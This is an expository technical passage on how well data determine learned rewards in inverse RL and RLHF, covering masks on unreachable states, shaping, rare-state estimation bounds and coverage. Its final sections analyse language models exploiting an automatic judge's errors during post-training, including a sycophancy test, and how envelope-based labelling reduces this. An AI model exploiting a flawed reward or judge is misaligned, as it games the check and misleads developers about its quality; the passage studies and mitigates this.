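If people compare only steps out of the same state, V(s) cancels from every comparison, and the choices no longer show that the program should subtract it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that, for rewards that depend only on the state, if such comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value V plus a constant.

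In one example, an agent moves from a waiting state to a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1 per period, and from there it can move on to a goal with a large reward. After the goal it returns to the waiting state, where it usually has to spend a long time. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal is one move away, so an agent trained on value as if it were reward stays there forever. Its average reward is then −1 per period, the lowest that any policy can earn.

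## States that trajectories seldom or never reach

The results so far mostly assume that an observer has seen every feasible trajectory, often enough to know its return or its place in a ranking. At a given state, real data can fall short of this in four ways:

1. No policy can reach the state.
2. Some policy could reach it, but no recorded trajectory does.
3. A few recorded trajectories pass through it, among many that do not.
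4. Trajectories pass through it only in their first few steps and never come back.

More data of the same kind will determine the reward at a state that trajectories seldom reach, but it can't help if they cannot reach the state at all. It also may not help if every trajectory leaves the state early and never returns.

### States that no policy can reach

Suppose the road from the depot to the market closes, so the courier can only go through the station. No return then includes the reward for moving from the market to the harbour, so that reward could be 5, 500 or −500 without changing any return. Skalse and colleagues call an arbitrary change of reward on a chosen set of transitions a *mask*. A mask on transitions that never occur is always an invisible change.

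Shaping can raise the reward for entering a state only if it lowers the reward for leaving it, whereas a mask can change the reward for a single transition. In the rank test, an outcome that never occurs has a column of zeros, so each such outcome adds one free parameter to the reward.

With the road closed, the move from the depot to the market is *impossible*, because the dynamics never produce it. The move from the market to the harbour is still possible but *unreachable*, because no trajectory from the depot gets to the market. The data determine which of these moves a mask can affect. An agent with an entropy bonus takes every action with positive probability, so with unlimited data it visits every reachable state. By Theorem 3.4 of Skalse and colleagues, the agent's trajectories then determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and a mask on all unreachable transitions.

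If the compared clips can begin in any state, the comparisons leave rewards unconstrained only on impossible transitions. People can judge a clip of a courier setting out from the market even if no courier can get there from the depot. Researchers with a simulator can therefore shrink the mask of unconstrained transitions by placing the agent directly in states it would never reach by itself.

In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the identification results for agents with an entropy bonus to continuous spaces. In these spaces, the agent's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and arbitrary changes on sets of states and actions that its trajectories reach with probability zero. These sets are the same for every bounded reward, because the bonus spreads the agent's choices over all available actions.

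For example, a drone that chooses its flying height at random has zero probability of flying at exactly 2 metres, so the data can't rule out a reward of 1,000 for doing so. An agent with the entropy bonus would behave as if this reward did not exist, but an agent that maximises only its return would fly at exactly 2 metres.

A mask does no harm as long as the masked states remain unreachable. Skalse and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible if a learned reward is used in an environment with very different reachable states. The reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, or how it fills gaps in the data.

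### States that the agent avoids

Now suppose the road is open and the discount factor is 0.9 again, so the market route returns 6.5 and the station route returns 6.7. A courier who never makes mistakes always goes through the station, so the market never appears in the data even though it is reachable.

Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues covers this case. The reward at an unvisited state can vary greatly, but not arbitrarily, because the agent could have gone there and chose not to. The courier's behaviour shows that the market route is worth less than the station route. The move from the market to the harbour could still earn 500, but then the move from the depot to the market must earn little enough to keep the market route worse. With a reward of −500 for that move, the route would return −500 + 0.9 × 500 = −50. With a reward of 2, it would return 452, and the courier would have taken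 it.

How much we can infer from a route's absence in the data depends on how the agent chooses. If the courier has an entropy bonus with weight 1 and the routes differ in return by only 0.2, it will take the market route on about 45% of trips. If none of 1,000 trips goes through the market, the chance per trip is probably below 0.3%, in which case the gap in return is at least log(0.997/0.003) ≈ 5.8, but the data don't give an upper limit.

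A state's absence from the trajectories is evidence about the reward only if the agent was free to visit that state. If an experimenter chose which trajectories to show to human judges, a missing state reflects the experimenter's choices and is not evidence about the reward.

### States that the agent leaves for good

An agent can also pass through a state on every trajectory without revealing that state's reward. Shehab and colleagues found examples on a five-by-five grid. Their agent has an entropy bonus, starts in one fixed cell and moves for 15 steps. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays put.

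On the open grid, the agent's behaviour determines a stationary reward up to a constant, wherever it starts, as long as the agent can stay in place. In two other versions, Shehab and colleagues restricted how the agent can move:

- In one, the agent starts inside a strip of cells that it can leave but not enter from outside.
- In the other, it starts in the bottom left corner, and a wall forces it to keep moving up the left column until it has passed the wall.

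In both versions the reward is no longer unique, and the undetermined part lies in the strip and in the left column.

In the wall example, the agent passes through each walled cell once on its way up, at a fixed time step. If it never comes back, adding 5 to every reward in one of these cells raises all returns by the same discounted amount. The change thus acts like a per-period constant, which can be chosen separately for each walled cell. Differences between actions within a walled cell are not arbitrary, although Shehab and colleagues describe the rewards there that way. All four actions lead to the same next cell, so the agent's choices directly show which actions it prefers.

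An early visit hides the reward only if the agent's choices can't affect how often the agent collects it. If the agent could wait in a walled cell, it would collect another 5 each period, and its willingness to wait would reveal the change. If it could return to the column later, its choice of whether to return would also reveal the change, because that choice would depend on the rewards there.

An agent that starts in one corner needs at least eight moves to reach the opposite corner, so it can't make a choice there before date 8. For their test of uniqueness, Shehab and colleagues therefore use only the equations for states that the agent can occupy at each date.

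They also show that an assumption about the form of the reward can help determine it when trajectories miss some states. Suppose the reward depends only on the agent's distances from a burger restaurant and a charging station, with an unknown weight for each distance. Of the four placements of these landmarks that they tried on the walled grid, three determined the reward exactly and one determined it up to a constant. A constant stays free if the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to 8 in every cell.

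The agent's choices elsewhere on the grid show both weights, and the formula then gives the rewards in the left column. But if the agent also dislikes something that exists only in that column, those rewards are wrong and its behaviour can't reveal the mistake.

### Three wrong rewards for the same state

A reward at the market can be wrong because of a mask, a shaping change or too little data. The table gives an example of each, with γ = 0.9. The station route returns 6.7 in every example.

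| | Depot → market | Market → harbour | Return of the market route |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Mask, learned while the road was closed | 2 | 500 | 452 |
| Shaping, with a potential of 10 at the market | 11 | −5 | 6.5 |
| Error from a small sample | 2 | 5.4 | 6.86 |

The shaped rewards are the ones from the courier's first example, so the courier still chooses the station route. Kang stresses that richer data from the same agent and environment can't remove the ambiguity.

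The mask and the sampling error both make the market route look better than it is, and a courier misled by either loses 0.2 per trip once the road is open. An analyst can correct the sampling error by collecting more trips of the same kind. Correcting the error from the mask requires at least some trips or clips that include the market, however many more trips through the station the analyst collects.

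### How precisely data fix the reward at a rare state

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and leave finite data sets to future work. A short calculation shows that the reward at a rare state quickly becomes uncertain when data are finite.

Suppose people compare n pairs of whole trajectories and choose by the exponential formula with β = 1. The trajectories come independently from one policy. Each passes through a certain state with probability p and, if it does, collects that state's reward θ once, without discounting. Suppose also that the analyst knows all the other rewards, which gives the best possible chance of inferring θ.

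1. The reward θ affects a comparison only if exactly one of the two trajectories passes through the state. If both do, θ cancels. The probability that exactly one does is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).
2. In such a pair, the person chooses the trajectory through the state with some probability q. The Fisher information, which measures how strongly the choices respond to a small change in θ, is q(1 − q). It is at most 1/4, when the two trajectories are equally good.
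3. All n comparisons together therefore provide average information of at most n × 2p(1 − p) × 1/4 = np(1 − p)/2.

By the Cramér–Rao bound, the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate is at least 1 divided by the square root of the information:

standard deviation of the estimate of θ ≥ √(2/(np(1 − p))).

With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimate of θ, the state's reward, is about 0.03 if half of the trajectories pass through the state and about 0.45 if one in 1,000 does. Only about 20 comparisons depend on θ in the rare case, compared with about 5,000 in the common case. The analyst would need about 2.5 million comparisons to estimate the rare state's reward as precisely as the common one's.

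These figures are optimistic. If the two trajectories in each informative pair differ in return by 3, people choose the better one about 95% of the time whether θ is slightly higher or lower, so the bound rises from 0.45 to about 1.05. Estimating other rewards at the same time can only increase the error.

The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a state that 99.9% of trajectories visit is as hard to learn about as one that 0.1% visit. At p = 1 the bound is infinite because every trajectory collects θ, and comparing whole trajectories cannot reveal a constant they all share.

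A rare state can also be missing from the data by chance. If one trajectory in 10,000 passes through a state, the probability that 10,000 comparisons, which contain 20,000 trajectories, include none that pass through it is about 13.5%. In that case the analyst has no direct evidence about θ, even though any policy like the one that produced the data can reach the state.

### What the error costs

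Under the policy that produced the data, an error of 0.45 at a state with p = 0.001 changes the expected return by 0.001 × 0.45 = 0.00045. Under a policy that reaches that state 90% of the time, the same error changes the expected return by 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.4.

For example, suppose a visit to the state lowers the return by 0.4, but the estimate is 0.45 too high, giving a gain of 0.05. A program that uses the estimate to choose actions will steer towards the state. If it gets there 90% of the time, it loses 0.36 per trajectory on average, compared with 0.0004 for the original policy.

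Optimisation tends to pick out errors of this kind. Suppose 100 rare states each have a true reward of zero, and the errors in their estimated rewards are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.45. The highest estimate will be about 1.1 on average, and a program that can choose freely among the states will go to the one with that estimate.

Rarely visited states are harmless if the environment, rather than the policy that recorded the trajectories, makes them rare. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) sets aside states that every policy reaches with low probability. A learning program could never visit them often enough for a reliable estimate, but if rewards are bounded, no policy can gain or lose much there. The harmful states are those that the recorded trajectories seldom visit but a new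 policy can visit often.

### Small weighted errors and large rewards errors

A learned reward can have a strong overall guarantee even when little is known about its values in rare states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight errors by the curvature of the loss, using a matrix called the Hessian. They proved the d/n limit on the weighted squared error and showed that an estimate can reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Their earlier bound on reward parameters required the agent to visit all states often enough, but the new bound does not.

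It can do without that requirement because the weights already allow for rare visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the Hessian is an average over the states the agent visits, so states with few visits contribute little to it. Suppose only θ is unknown, the entropy bonus has weight 1, and the agent's own choices take it through the state with probability p. The curvature is then p(1 − p), the variance of the number of visits. For large n, the weighted squared error is 1/n on average, so a typical error e in the reward satisfies

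p(1 − p)·e² ≈ 1/n.

With 10,000 observed trajectories, the weighted error is 0.0001 whatever p is. But e is about 0.02 for a state with p = 0.5 and about 0.32 for a state with p = 0.001. An analyst who reports only the weighted error would give the same figure for both states.

The weighted error is the right measure for imitation in the same environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with enough data, it is proportional, up to constants, to a standard distance between the agent's trajectories and those that the learned reward produces. A wrong reward at a state the agent rarely visits barely changes the resulting trajectories.

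The ordinary error matters more in a new environment where the agent visits the state often. We bound it by dividing the weighted squared error by the smallest curvature in any direction, which multiplies the weighted squared error by about 1,000 in the rare case. The smaller that curvature is, the more trajectories are needed before the guarantee applies.

### Coverage

The error bound that Jia and colleagues proved for fitted step rewards contains a factor C, which theorists call *coverage*. To define C, they compare a new policy's chance of reaching a state and taking an action there with the data policy's chance of doing the same. C is the largest ratio of the first chance to the second over all states and actions, and a smaller C makes the bound tighter. If the new policy visits a state 90% of the time and the data policy visits it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 900.

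Giving every state some chance of appearing in the data isn't enough. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that guarantees can be weak even with full support, because they depend on the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the comparisons. This eigenvalue measures how much the compared items vary in the direction where they vary least. In the calculation for the rare state, the corresponding number, 2p(1 − p), is positive but only 0.002.

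Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a program that learns from n recorded trajectories of H steps, each with a single score that equals its return on average. Under assumptions about the functions the program can represent, they prove that its policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

H² · √(C/n),

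where C is the coverage of the best policy. With C = 900, the program needs 900 times as many trajectories as with C = 1 for the same guarantee. The same bound holds for pairwise comparisons of trajectories, apart from constants that depend on how people choose.

Only the best policy's coverage matters because the program is pessimistic. It evaluates each candidate policy under a reward that fits the scores fairly well but makes the policy look bad compared with the data. A policy therefore gains little by visiting a state whose reward could plausibly be low, even if the best single estimate of that reward is high. As a result, the program may miss a rare state that really is valuable. The bound accounts for this through C, which is large if the best policy often visits such a state.

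Ren and Xie also prove that no method can improve on the factor H²/√n, even when C is at most 2 and every action has a deterministic outcome. A method that sees the reward of each step, rather than only the total, can do better by a factor of H.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper, proved lower bounds for learning from comparisons that involve the coverage of whole trajectories instead of single steps. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a particular action at each of 20 steps, the ratio is 2 for a single step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole sequence. The paper concluded that single-step coverage cannot suffice without further assumptions, for example about the structure of the reward. Ren and Xie's guarantee holds only under further assumptions, including that the program's value functions can represent the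 result of each planning step for any candidate reward.

The better result requires an additive score. Suppose instead that a trajectory scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie show that any method may then need a number of trajectories that grows like 2^H, even when the data cover every step well. For example, if one of two actions succeeds at each of 20 steps and the data policy chooses at random, only about one trajectory in a million scores 1. With an additive score, partial successes would also provide information about each step.

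### Low average error and high regret

A learned reward can fit its data very well on average and still lead to a bad policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a language model that developers train against an automatic judge because human labels cost too much. The paper treats each complete output as a single item, so rare outputs take the place of rare states.

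In their simplest example, a good output has a true reward of 0 and a bad output has a true reward of −1, but the judge wrongly gives bad outputs a positive score. Suppose this score is 1 and one in 1,000 of the original model's outputs is bad. On the model's own outputs, the judge is then exactly right 99.9% of the time, and its mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

As in direct preference optimization, training weights each output's probability by exp(η × score), where η = 1/β measures how hard the developers optimise. Bad outputs make up about 13% of what the trained model produces with η = 5, about 52% with η = 7, and about 96% with η = 10. The average true reward falls from −0.001 to about −0.96, although the judge's error on the original outputs has not changed.

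Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general bound that explains the example. If h is the true reward and r the learned one,

regret ≤ (η/2) × coverage factor × variance of (h − r) on the labelled outputs.

Regret here includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The bound uses the variance because adding a constant to every reward does not increase regret. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the labelled data, where training may use r, h or any mixture of the two. In the example with η = 10, labels from the original model give a factor of about 957, so the bound guarantees little even when the variance is tiny.

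*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also finds that the error from a shift between the reward model's training data and the outputs it later scores depends on both the reward model's training error and a coverage coefficient. More labels on outputs like those already in the training data can improve the fit. Labels on outputs closer to those of the trained model can also reduce the mismatch.

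An example with distinct bad outputs shows how much the source of the labels matters. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and a human label corrects the judge only for the output that received it. With η = 10, a theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that even after about 71,000 labels on the original model's outputs, there is at least a 95% probability that the trained model will produce bad outputs more than 70% of the time.

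They propose drawing the outputs for labelling from an *envelope* instead. For each output, they find the highest probability it could have after training on any reward in a plausible set, then sample outputs in proportion to these probabilities. This minimises the worst possible coverage factor. In the example, about 1,500 labels are then enough to correct all 100 bad outputs with at least 95% probability, provided the plausible set is wide enough.

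In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels from the original model's outputs did not stop exploitation of the judge's errors, but correcting it with labels from the envelope reduced it. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the judge's scores, which developers usually can't check before they have the labels.
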